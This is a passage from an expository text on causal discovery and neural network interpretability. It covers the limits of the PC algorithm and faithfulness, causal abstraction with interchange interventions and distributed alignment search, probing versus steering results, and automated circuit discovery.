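So for any sample size, there is a model that satisfies both conditions and for which the test will probably give the wrong answer. Carnegie Mellon University's *Theory of Causation*, a summary of the philosophy department's research, acknowledges the difficulty. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines had shown that their methods reach the truth as the data grow without limit, but this result does not establish how likely the methods are to be near the truth at a particular sample size.

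In 2003 James Robins and colleagues, including Scheines and Spirtes, proved that better tests cannot fix this. If there may be hidden common causes, no method that assumes only the two conditions can guarantee a low error rate at any finite sample size. Kevin Kelly and Conor Mayo-Wilson showed that an inferred arrow can also reverse any number of times as data come in before it settles. In simulations with the group's own software, they repeatedly made the same arrow flip twice.

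A natural repair is to assume that every dependence is strong enough to detect unless the graph implies that it is zero. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Spirtes and his former student Jiji Zhang found stronger versions of the faithfulness condition that, with revised algorithms, allow guarantees for finite samples.

Caroline Uhler and colleagues showed in 2013 that the requirement PC would need fails for a surprisingly large share of linear models. To see why this is plausible, suppose X affects Y both directly and through M, and each of the three coefficients is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The total effect of X on Y is then within 0.1 of zero in about 10% of models. The number of possible near misses also grows quickly with the number of variables, since each combination of a pair and a set to hold fixed could produce one. Four variables allow 24 such combinations,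 and ten allow 11,520.

These results greatly weaken the argument from zero volume. Exact cancellations may almost never happen by chance, but near cancellations are common, and a researcher with a few hundred observations cannot tell the two apart.

### The debate with Humphreys and Freedman

Humphreys and Freedman (1996), in *The grand leap*, attacked the programme as a whole. They granted that the algorithms were impressive as computing and that the mathematics might be of some interest. But they argued that the methods had no real successes, solved a problem far from the one researchers face with imperfect data, and did not settle what causation is. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines answered the next year in *Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search*. Korb and Wallace (1997) also responded, in *In search of the philosopher's stone*.

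The complaint about the meaning of causation doesn't count against the theory, because the theory needs only the two conditions. Someone can use them to learn which variables affect which without first defining causation. Scheines thinks that two thousand years of attempts to define it in simpler terms have failed, and he doesn't offer another. He prefers an account like Woodward's, which he admits is circular.

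The complaint about imperfect data is much stronger, and the 2003 proof supports it. Spirtes and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They wrote in their preface that the theorems alone don't establish how reliable the methods are in the short run, and they ran many simulations to estimate this. But a simulation measures the error rate only for the kinds of models its programmer chose, and real systems may differ.

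The book analyses many real data sets, on subjects from students' college plans to the growth of marsh grass. Carnegie Mellon University lists later applications, including a study of charitable giving in which the apparent impact of a donation accounted for the link between giving and sympathy for those in need. Another study, based on the log files of a tutoring program, suggested that children learn fractions better if they understand the concepts before they practise the arithmetic. The university has an interest in a favourable account, and a graph from observational data counts as a success only when somebody checks it independently. The fractions result is still useful because a school could test it in an experiment.

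### What later work changed

Some of the repairs replace the faithfulness condition with a weaker one. The minimality condition, already in the 1993 book, requires only that removing any arrow from the graph would break the causal Markov condition. This is enough to identify the true graph in the case of the cancelling paths if we know that X comes before M and M before Y. Y depends on X when M is held fixed, and on M when X is held fixed, so both arrows into Y have to stay. Without the time order, the false graph X → M ← Y also meets the minimality condition.

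Other work uses more of the data than the independences among the recorded variables. Carnegie Mellon University reports that algorithms can draw more causal conclusions if the quantities do not follow a normal distribution. For example, let A and e be independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let C = A + e. If we predict C from A, what is left over is e, which is independent of A. If we predict A from C, the best straight line is C/2, and what is left over is (A − e)/2. This is always 0 when C is 2 or −2, and always 1 or −1 when C is 0, so it depends on C. Only the true direction gives a leftover that is independent of the variable used to predict. PC cannot find this direction, since A → C and C → A are Markov equivalent. If A and e were normally distributed, the leftover would be independent in both directions, so this method could not find the direction either.

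Researchers have also found new limits. David Danks and Sergey Plis studied what happens when measurements are slower than the system being measured. Brain cells communicate within about a tenth of a second, while a typical brain scanner takes a measurement about every two seconds. A search on such data can miss connections, add false ones and reverse the direction of real ones. Danks and Erich Kummerfeld proved that no method can guarantee both that it will converge on the truth in a stable system and that it will have some chance of noticing, within a known time, that the system has changed.

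All these methods also start from a set of variables chosen by researchers, and the causal Markov condition may hold for one set and fail for another. In the pool table example, the condition fails if we record only that the cue ball hit something, but holds for the same shot if we record the ball's momentum. Spirtes has studied how far the condition still holds when researchers replace one set with another.

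## Causal abstraction: when a network implements an algorithm

Causal abstraction is the theory of when a high-level causal model correctly describes a more detailed system, given a translation between their variables. Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard and their colleagues write an algorithm as a small structural causal model, which serves as the high-level model, and hold that a network implements the algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching results. They need the translation because the algorithms that researchers attribute to networks have variables like "the name that occurs twice", and there may be no single unit that corresponds to such a variable.

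### From cholesterol to neural networks

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with cholesterol. Doctors once thought that total cholesterol affected the risk of heart disease, and researchers tested this with diets that raised or lowered it. In some experiments more cholesterol led to less heart disease, and in others it led to more. The total is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can raise it by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so no causal model that contains only the total can predict both effects correctly. Temperature is a better high-level variable, because we can predict how heating a gas changes its pressure without tracking the molecules.

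Rubenstein and colleagues turned this into a general condition. It uses two functions. The first, τ, translates a complete state of the detailed system into a state of the high-level model, and is often called an alignment map. The second, ω, matches each permitted intervention on the detailed system with one on the high-level model. For a network N, an algorithm A and an intervention i, the condition is:

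τ(Run(N, i)) = Run(A, ω(i)), for every permitted i

In words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same result as running the algorithm under the matching intervention. Rubenstein and colleagues stated this for probability distributions. The version here, for systems without randomness, comes from Geiger and colleagues.

Every intervention on the algorithm must also have at least one counterpart in the network, and if one intervention includes another, ω must preserve that inclusion. For example, if one intervention removes a light bulb and another removes that bulb and one more, the translation of the larger intervention must include the translation of the smaller. Exact description is transitive, unlike counterfactual dependence. If a program exactly describes some hardware and a flowchart exactly describes the program, the flowchart exactly describes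 the hardware.

The condition turned out to be too easy to meet. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a case in which it still holds after a causal link is deleted from the high-level model, and adds that the condition is weaker when it covers few interventions. For example, suppose we permit interventions only on the toy network's input X, and propose a high-level model in which the idle unit R produces the output: R ← X, Y ← R. Setting X to 0 or 1 gives R and Y the same value as X in both the network and the model, so the equation holds, although R has no effect on Y in the network. If we also permit interventions on R, the equation fails, because setting R to 1 when X is 0 makes Y 0 in the network and 1 in the model.

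Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern tightened the definition in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). In their version, τ determines ω, so nobody can pick a convenient matching of interventions. Their "strong" version also requires the equation to hold for every possible intervention on the high-level model, which excludes the false model of R. They noted that this requirement is sometimes too strict, and that leaving out some interventions can still give a sensible abstraction.

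*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable corresponds to its own group of units. The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to variables spread over units shared with other variables.

### Three equality gates in a small network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) works through a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and apes. The participant sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

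With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, this algorithm is a circuit of three equality gates. A gate gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise:

B₁ = [A₁ = A₂], B₂ = [A₃ = A₄], C = [B₁ = B₂]

The network has four inputs, two layers of four units and one output. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero.

- **First layer:** H₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂), H₂ = ReLU(X₂ − X₁), H₃ = ReLU(X₃ − X₄), H₄ = ReLU(X₄ − X₃)
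- **Second layer:** K₁ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂ − H₃ − H₄), K₂ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄ − H₁ − H₂), K₃ = ReLU(H₁ + H₂), K₄ = ReLU(H₃ + H₄)
- **Output:** Y = ReLU(K₁ + K₂ − 0.99K₃ − 0.99K₄)

(The matrix printed in the paper lacks the minus signs before 0.99. Without them, the network would get the input 1, 0, 1, 0 wrong.)

H₁ and H₂ together stand for the gate B₁. If the first two inputs are equal, both units are 0, and otherwise one of them is 1. So the alignment map sets B₁ to 1 when H₁ = H₂. H₃ and H₄ stand for B₂ in the same way. C is 1 when Y is 0 or less. The map leaves out the second layer because it corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

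We test this alignment with an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, the base, and take the replacement value from a run on another input, the source. Suppose the base is 1, 1, 1, 0, the source is 1, 0, 0, 0, and we want to replace B₁. In the network, we do this by copying H₁ and H₂ from the source run into the base run.

| | Base run | Source run | Base run with B₁ from the source |
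|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit: B₁, B₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Circuit: C** | **0** | **0** | **1** |
| Network: H₁ to H₄ | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Network: K₁ to K₄ | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Network: Y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **Y translated into C** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

The circuit and the network give the same answer. The swap also changes the answer to one that neither the base nor the source gives on its own, so the two units cannot just be carrying the source's answer into the base run.

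Geiger and colleagues prove that we can reach any alignment of this kind in three steps: dropping some units, merging others into groups, and merging values that make no difference. Here we drop the second layer, merge H₁ with H₂ and H₃ with H₄, and treat "H₁ is 1" and "H₂ is 1" as the same value, "different".

### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap is weak evidence, so Geiger and colleagues measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. The equality network has 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, which makes 256 swaps of B₁. If we align B₁ with H₁ and H₂, the outputs match after all 256.

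If we align B₁ with H₁ alone, 176 of the 256 swaps match, or 69%. Aligning B₁ with a unit that has no effect on the output would give 50%, because the base and the source have the same value of B₁ in half of the swaps, and in those swaps replacing it should change nothing. An accuracy score therefore means little without the score that an irrelevant component would get.

We can apply the same measure to the toy network. Let the high-level model be V ← X, Y ← V, so that the algorithm stores the input and outputs what it stored. There are four combinations of base and source:

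| Component aligned with V | All four swaps | The two swaps with different inputs |
|---|---|---|
| R | 50% | 0% |
| M | 75% | 50% |
| M and B together | 100% | 100% |

M alone fails when the base is 1 and the source is 0. The model gives 0, but the network still gives 1 because the backup unit, B, takes over. If we also copy B from the source run, B stays at 0 and the network gives 0. So the toy network implements this one-step algorithm, but the algorithm's variable V corresponds to the main unit and its backup together.

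The table also shows how much the score depends on the choice of swaps. If every source were the same as its base, the accuracy would measure only how often the network and the high-level model give the same answer in normal runs, and R would score 100%.

Interchange intervention accuracy is one of many ways to measure an approximate match. A researcher has to choose how to compare two results, how often to try each intervention, and how to summarise the comparisons. An example from Geiger and colleagues shows the effect of the choice of summary. One program adds two whole numbers and keeps the last digit of the sum. Another adds the last digits of the two numbers and keeps the whole result. For 7 and 5, the first gives 2 and the second gives 12. The two programs agree for 55 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits and differ by 10 for the rest. These comparisons can be summarised as a 55%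 match rate, an average error of 4.5, or a largest error of 10.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern, uses the largest error. This is better for anyone relying on an explanation in a dangerous situation, because an average can hide a few bad failures. But finding the largest error is seldom practical for a language model, since nobody can try every input.

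### Distributed alignment search

The equality network was designed so that each gate has its own pair of units. Variables in a trained network usually share units, so copying the values of a few units from another run partly changes several variables at once.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. In between, it stores them in two units after a rotation of 20 degrees:

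Y₁ = 0.94X₁ + 0.34X₂, Y₂ = −0.34X₁ + 0.94X₂

The output unit computes 1.28Y₁ + 0.60Y₂, which equals X₁ + X₂ apart from rounding, and checks whether this is 2. Suppose the base is 0, 1 and the source is 1, 0. If we replace only the first stored input, the algorithm holds 1, 1 and outputs 1. If we copy Y₁ from the source, the units hold 0.94 and 0.94, the weighted sum is 1.77, and the output is 0. But if we first undo the rotation in both runs, we get 0, 1 and 1, 0. Copying the first number from the source then gives 1, 1, which we rotate back to get 1.28 and 0.60. The weighted sum is 2 and the output is 1, as in the algorithm.

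In a trained network nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search finds one by trial and correction:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions of its activations each high-level variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on a base and a source and rotate both sets of activations, starting with an arbitrary rotation.
3. Copy the dimensions assigned to the variable from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the run continue.
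4. Compare the output with that of the high-level model after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to make a match more likely. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The network's weights stay the same throughout. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains, researchers also set aside some dimensions for activity that doesn't matter to the task, and measure accuracy on new interventions after training to guard against a rotation that only fits the training pairs. Unlike a probe, distributed alignment search looks for directions that change the output in the right way when researchers swap the values along them.

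Copying a direction differs from an ordinary intervention on units because its effect on each unit depends on what the network computed for that unit. Geiger and colleagues accept such operations if they combine the way interventions do. Changing two different variables must give the same result in either order, and changing the same variable twice must have the same effect as making only the second change. Setting the tens digit of a number to 7 and its last digit to 4 meets both requirements, although the two digits are part of the same number. An operation that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 fails the second, because doing it twice restores the original value.

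The search can take a lot of computation because it tests one place in the network at a time, and a model with 12 layers reading a 15-token prompt has 180 combinations of layer and position. *PLOT* (2026) proposes narrowing the search by first comparing the effects of interventions on the algorithm's variables with the effects of interventions at many places in the network.

A rotation will also miss variables that the network does not store as directions. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, to repeat a sequence. The networks stored each symbol's identity as a direction and its position in the sequence as a length along that direction. If a symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, so no rotation could separate them.

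### What the method has found

In the main early test, in 2023, Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the puzzle of the two pairs, which some cognitive scientists had thought required a mind that manipulates symbols. The network solved it, even for objects it had not seen before, but its method was not apparent from its weights. The researchers first looked for groups of units that behaved like the two equality gates and found none. But after they applied a learned rotation to a hidden layer, the three-gate algorithm was an abstraction of the network. This is good evidence that training on examples alone can produce something like the algorithm psychologists had proposed, though the network and the task were both small.

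For comparison, the 2025 paper includes a version of the puzzle with three shapes and a hand-built network. This version has only 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, few enough to test every swap. Combining every base with every source gives 6,561 swaps for a single gate, and swapping both gates from separate sources gives 531,441. Geiger and colleagues report that the network and the algorithm agreed on all of them.

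Asiaee credits Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues with extending distributed alignment search to large language models, also in 2023. One task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers. In 2025 Huang and colleagues used variables located this way to predict how well models would do on changed versions of a task, for example with the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, the variables helped predict performance even where other methods could fail. Roughly, a model answered correctly when it processed the new input with an algorithm it already used. This result matters more than another high accuracy score because a prediction about new inputs could have been wrong.

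*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applied the theory to how Llama, a language model from Meta, reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as months. It concluded that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition. Such a model would find the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February, without needing separate arithmetic for a cycle of twelve. Both procedures give the same answer, so distinguishing them requires evidence from inside the model.

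### One language for several methods

Part of the case for causal abstraction is that it covers most of what interpretability researchers already do. Besides activation patching, it covers several methods that amount to testing a very small high-level model, as Geiger and colleagues show:

| Method | Variables in the high-level model | The model is exact if |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation analysis | the input, a layer, the output | changing only the layer changes the output as much as changing the whole input |
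| Removing a concept | the input, a switch, the output | turning on the switch, which ablates a component, removes one ability and leaves the rest |
| Circuit analysis | the input, a switch, the output | the behaviour survives when the switch cuts every connection outside the circuit |

The high-level model behind a circuit analysis has a variable for whether the other connections are cut, but none for a name or a position. So a circuit that passes the test is enough to produce the behaviour, but the test gives no evidence about what any head in the circuit contributes. To support the claim that a head copies a name, researchers need a high-level model with a variable for the name, and they have to swap that variable's value.

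Causal abstraction also covers steering, if ω matches additions to the network's activations with changes to the high-level model. But Geiger and colleagues warn that steering can succeed with a direction along which the activations have the same value on every normal input. An interchange intervention on such a direction would do nothing, since the base and the source never differ along it. Steering with it controls the network, but the direction may not be part of how the network normally reaches its answers.

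Causal abstraction is useful in practice because researchers who use it have to write down the algorithm, the translation and the permitted interventions, which makes it possible to check a claim that would otherwise be vague. Describing two methods in the same terms does not make either of them more reliable, and researchers used patching and ablation successfully without the theory.

### Computing as a causal notion

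Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes a physical object compute something. In 1967 Hilary Putnam suggested that one should be able to map the object's states onto the states of a program so that the object passes through them in the right order. This condition is far too easy to meet, because a rock passes through a series of slightly different states in an afternoon, and somebody could pair them with the steps of any program. Putnam himself and John Searle later used arguments of this kind against such accounts.

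David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a computation's states have parts, and that an object that implements the computation must have corresponding parts with the same causal relations among them. The rock does not implement the program, because changing one part of it would not change its later states in the way the program requires. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt this view and use causal abstraction to define "the same causal relations". On their definition, a system implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the system. A network that gives the right answers may still not implement the computation, because its inner parts must also respond correctly to interventions.

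They use the same idea to explain how an internal state can represent something. Following earlier work by Harding, they ask whether the state carries information about the thing, whether the system uses that information for its task, and whether the state could be wrong. A successful probe establishes only the first. The gate B₂ passes all three tests as a representation of "the second pair matches". Its value correlates with whether the pair matches, the circuit needs it to compute the answer, and setting it to 0 when the objects match makes the circuit give the wrong output.

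The third test gets harder when the match is approximate. Suppose a trained network treats one pair of different objects as the same. One can say that it implements the equality algorithm but misrepresents that pair, or one can write a more complicated algorithm with an exception for the pair, which fits the network perfectly and involves no misrepresentation. The more complicated algorithm meets the definition better because its fit is exact. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still be the better explanation, for instance because it is likely to predict more.

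Some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny that computational explanations are causal. For work on neural networks, the causal view has the advantage that researchers can test it by experiment, but the result depends on which translations they permit. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that with no limit on the translations, almost every network implements almost every algorithm. Even a restricted search can find an alignment that works through a spurious pathway, a problem that *Parasite Features* (2026) examines.

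## Is recording a network's activity enough to find causes in it?

Testing a causal abstraction requires intervening on the network many times. Someone who follows Hume or uses the PC algorithm would first try to learn as much as possible by watching the network run.

There are good reasons to start by recording. One run of GPT-2 small yields the activations of all 144 attention heads, whereas patching each head separately takes 144 more runs. Recording also leaves the network in states it reaches by itself, so the results don't come from activations that would never normally occur. And Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved that, under their two conditions, patterns of independence can reveal the direction of causation and rule out a hidden common cause.

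### What a successful probe shows

The usual way to analyse recorded activations is to train a probe on them. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer, Joshi and colleagues would accept that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. Three studies from 2019 and 2020 showed that the first claim can be true without the second. The networks they used are now obsolete, so their numbers are only of historical interest, but the problems they found remain.

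The first problem is that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network's activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a control task by randomly assigning one of the 45 part-of-speech labels to each distinct word and using that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's label.

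| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the second is almost as accurate on random labels. The control also changed which layer looked better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between real and random labels was larger on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

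*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objected that random labels do not guarantee that only the probe can learn the task. This seems right, because activations that identify a word also make it easier to look up the word's label, even an arbitrary one. Researchers still use such controls, and a clear difference between the probe and its control is informative. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the activations clearly contained parity (whether a count is odd or even), since probes for it were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes with labels shuffled between sequences stayed within 0.2 points of 50%.

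But a network's activity might contain information that the network doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. Yet probes could tell past from present in new sentences 78% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Probes of networks trained on the same amount of ordinary text were right 80% to 83% of the time.

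Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each word at the input. The researchers had taken these from GloVe, a ready-made set based on how often words occur near one another. When they started from random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, still above chance. In the last experiment, the network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance although it was noise, and they detected it better in networks with more units. So a property can be in the activations just because there is room for it, like the value of the idle unit R in the toy network.

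In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed the information to see whether the network's predictions got worse. They trained a linear probe on BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, deleted the directions the probe used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletions, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

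| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right afterwards | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

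The clearest case is phrase boundaries, which a probe could easily find in BERT's activations but which could be deleted without hurting BERT's performance. Deleting grammatical relations did hurt performance badly, but this is much weaker evidence that BERT uses them than it looks. The deletion removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in the activations at each position, and removing any 738 would ruin nearly all of BERT's performance.

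Across the six properties, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much deleting a property damaged BERT's predictions, though six is too few to say much about probes in general. The result also depended on the task. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, deleting information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions. Amnesic probing improves on plain probing because it intervenes on the network.

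### Do probes predict the effect of steering?

If a network uses the direction a probe has found, adding more of that direction should change what the network does. Several studies from 2026 tested this on current language models, with mixed results.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give the most careful comparison in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. For three models, they computed a range of directions, from the mean difference (the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it) to directions adjusted to separate the two groups as well as possible. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally, so that none could do better just because it was applied more strongly.

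The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96% to 98% of the time. But in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than to the probe. Steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect for truthfulness, but about the same effect for sentiment.

A small example shows why the two can differ. Suppose c is the concept and n is some unrelated background signal, and two units have the activations

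h₁ = c + n, h₂ = n

The best probe is h₁ − h₂, which gives c exactly. It puts as much weight on h₂ as on h₁, although h₂ contains nothing about the concept. The mean difference lies along h₁ alone. If later layers use only h₁, a push of length 1 along the probe's direction raises h₁ by 0.71, and the rest of the push changes h₂, which has no effect. If later layers compute h₁ − h₂, the same push has an effect of 1.41, and the probe's direction is better than the mean difference. The recorded values of h₁ and h₂ are identical in both cases.

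The mean difference does not always steer a model best, either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied a Llama model given conflicting instructions. The mean difference separated the cases best but scored only 0.156 on the measure of steering, while the average of four separately trained probes scored 0.530.

A probe's accuracy is also an unreliable guide to which layer to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared layers of speech recognition models. For one model and property, the correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there was 0.004, and for another pair it was 0.64. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that a probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, while steering at early layers had no effect.

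Billa did find a passive measurement that works better. It applies the network's own output matrix to the activations of a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, and checks whether the top token is the right answer. Across 24 concepts, this predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Billa also used it to choose a layer where steering could make the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer had no effect. Some of the correlation comes from concepts that scored about zero on both measures. Without them, it fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or higher on the larger ones.

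This is the best result for observation so far, but besides recordings it uses the part of the network's equations that describes how the output depends on the final activations. It also covers only single-token answers.

Recorded activity can also correlate with behavior because of ordinary confounding. People who are behind tend to take more risks while a loss is still open than after they have settled it. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes open from settled outcomes, then had the model choose bets between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The model bet 84 francs more when a prompt scored one standard deviation higher along this direction. When the researchers controlled for things like the topic and the amount of money in the prompt, the difference shrank to 5 francs, which could easily be chance.

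The steering results matched the adjusted figure. The median bet did not change at any steering strength, and the average rose by 7 to 15 francs whether the researchers steered towards "settled" or towards "open". So adjusting the records, much as Pearl adjusts for blood pressure, predicted the experiment's result. It helped that the researchers had constructed the prompts and knew what varied between them, which is seldom known for ordinary text.

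A network may use a direction even if an attempt to steer with it fails. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of a push at one layer faded within a few layers, but pushing at several layers had an effect that lasted to the output. Some probes do find directions that have a causal effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used 200 questions to fit a direction for whether an answer is correct, then tested it on 617 others. Pushing one way along this direction instead of the other changed the result by 9.1 percentage points, while a random direction changed it by −0.8. The direction also had a specific effect in five more models. Probes are therefore a reasonable way to find directions to test by experiment, but a probe's high accuracy is poor evidence of how the experiment will turn out.

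### Why independence tests fail without randomness

Probes test one property at a time, whereas discovery algorithms use the whole pattern of dependence between variables, so they might do better at finding causes. The toy network shows how discovery algorithms still go wrong.

In its normal runs, X, M, R and Y are always equal and B is always 0. Any two of the four equal variables are dependent. For R and Y, for example:

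P(R = 1, Y = 1) = 1/2, but P(R = 1) × P(Y = 1) = 1/4

Now hold M fixed at 1. R and Y are then always 1, and two constants are independent:

P(R = 1, Y = 1 | M = 1) = 1 = P(R = 1 | M = 1) × P(Y = 1 | M = 1)

The same happens at M = 0, and for every other pair and every third variable. B loses all its links at once, because a constant is independent of everything. A search that tests each remaining pair while holding each other variable fixed then deletes all six links among X, M, R and Y. Under the causal Markov condition, a graph without links implies that X and Y are independent, but they always agree in the records, so the researcher can at least see that something has gone wrong.

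The usual PC algorithm holds only current neighbours fixed, so it runs out of neighbours to hold fixed before it can delete the last link. If it takes the pairs in the order X–M, X–R, X–Y, M–R, M–Y, R–Y, the only link left is R–Y, which is not a real connection, and all the real connections have been deleted.

The causal Markov condition holds here, so the problem is that the faithfulness condition fails. The true graph has an arrow from X to M, and it doesn't imply that X and M are independent when R is held fixed. This independence holds only because R happens to be a perfect copy of X.

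Perfect copies are an extreme case of a problem in any network without internal randomness. Holding fixed everything that feeds a unit makes that unit constant, and so independent of the units it feeds. In a large network it may take hundreds of variables to fix one unit, so tests that hold only a few fixed can still be informative. But with limited data, near copies cause much the same problem as perfect ones.

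One response from discovery theorists, by Dan Geiger, Verma and Pearl, extends d-separation to variables whose causes completely determine them. This explains why M and R become constant when X is held fixed, but not why X becomes constant when R is held fixed, which happens only because copying can be undone.

Another response is to replace the faithfulness condition with the minimality condition and use the order of the layers. If we know that X comes first and that M and R cannot affect each other, three graphs remain, with X, M and R respectively as the cause of Y. This helps, but one graph still shows the idle unit producing the output, and all three leave out the backup unit.

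A researcher can also add the missing randomness, but that means intervening on the network, not just recording it. Suppose the researcher flips M and R independently in one run out of ten. Among the runs with X = 0, Y is then 1 exactly when M is 1, whatever R is, so the search can use the data to distinguish M from R.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* tries a compromise by changing the activations through the input. For each group of neurons, the method changes the input so that their activations shrink, and records which other neurons change. This keeps the network in states that some input can produce. In a small hand-built network that sorts points into four quadrants, the strongest links joined the neuron for a quadrant to the two earlier neurons that detect the signs of the coordinates, as one would hope.

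But these links ran in both directions, even though a later neuron in such a network cannot affect an earlier one. The neurons change together because the input affects both, as with R and Y. The method treats the links as evidence that neurons belong to the same feature, which is reasonable, but they are not good evidence of which neuron influences which. Untrained networks also produced structures of similar size, so a large structure does not show that the network has learned anything.

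### Circuit search compared with PC

Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, resembles PC in that both start with too many links and delete them one at a time. They differ in the information they are given and in what they test.

| | PC | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Records of the variables | The network, normal and altered prompts, a measure of the output and a threshold |
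| Starts with | A link between every pair of variables | Every connection between the network's components |
| Tests | Are two variables independent when others are held fixed? | How much does the output change if one connection carries its value from the altered run? |
| Deletes | Links between independent variables | Connections that change the output by less than the threshold |
| Gets directions from | Colliders | The known wiring |
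| Result | The class of graphs that fit the data | The connections that matter for one task |

Since the wiring of a neural network is already known, a circuit search only has to find which parts matter for a task. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections at the level of detail ACDC uses. For one task, completing a year so that it is later than another year, ACDC kept 68 of them, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

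We can run it on the toy network, with 1 as the normal input and 0 as the altered one. ACDC works backwards from the output:

1. **M → Y:** Y receives 0 from M instead of 1, and the output drops from 1 to 0. Keep it.
2. **B → Y:** B is 0 in both runs, so nothing changes. Delete it.
3. **M → B, X → B and X → R:** none of these can now reach the output. Delete them.
4. **X → M:** M becomes 0, and so does the output. Keep it.

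The result is X → M → Y, which is how the network normally produces its answer. The result leaves out R because ACDC can create a case that the records never contain, such as M = 0 while X = 1.

The result depends on the order of the tests. If we worked forwards and tested X → M first, the backup unit would take over, the output would stay at 1, and we would delete the connection. This would leave X → B → Y, a path the network uses only when M fails.

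The main practical complaint about ACDC is that it is slow on real models. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, report that ACDC often takes hours and misses some of the heads that people had found by hand. Faster methods estimate the effect of each patch from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. These estimates can exaggerate a connection's importance, and they are unreliable when the gradient is zero.

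Hsu and colleagues instead split each activation into a part that comes from a chosen component and a part that does not, and follow both through the network. On three standard tasks, their method took seconds and closely matched the circuits people had found by hand, scoring 97% on average, where chance is 50%. Matching hand-made circuits is a doubtful standard, though, because they may be incomplete or contain parts that don't matter.

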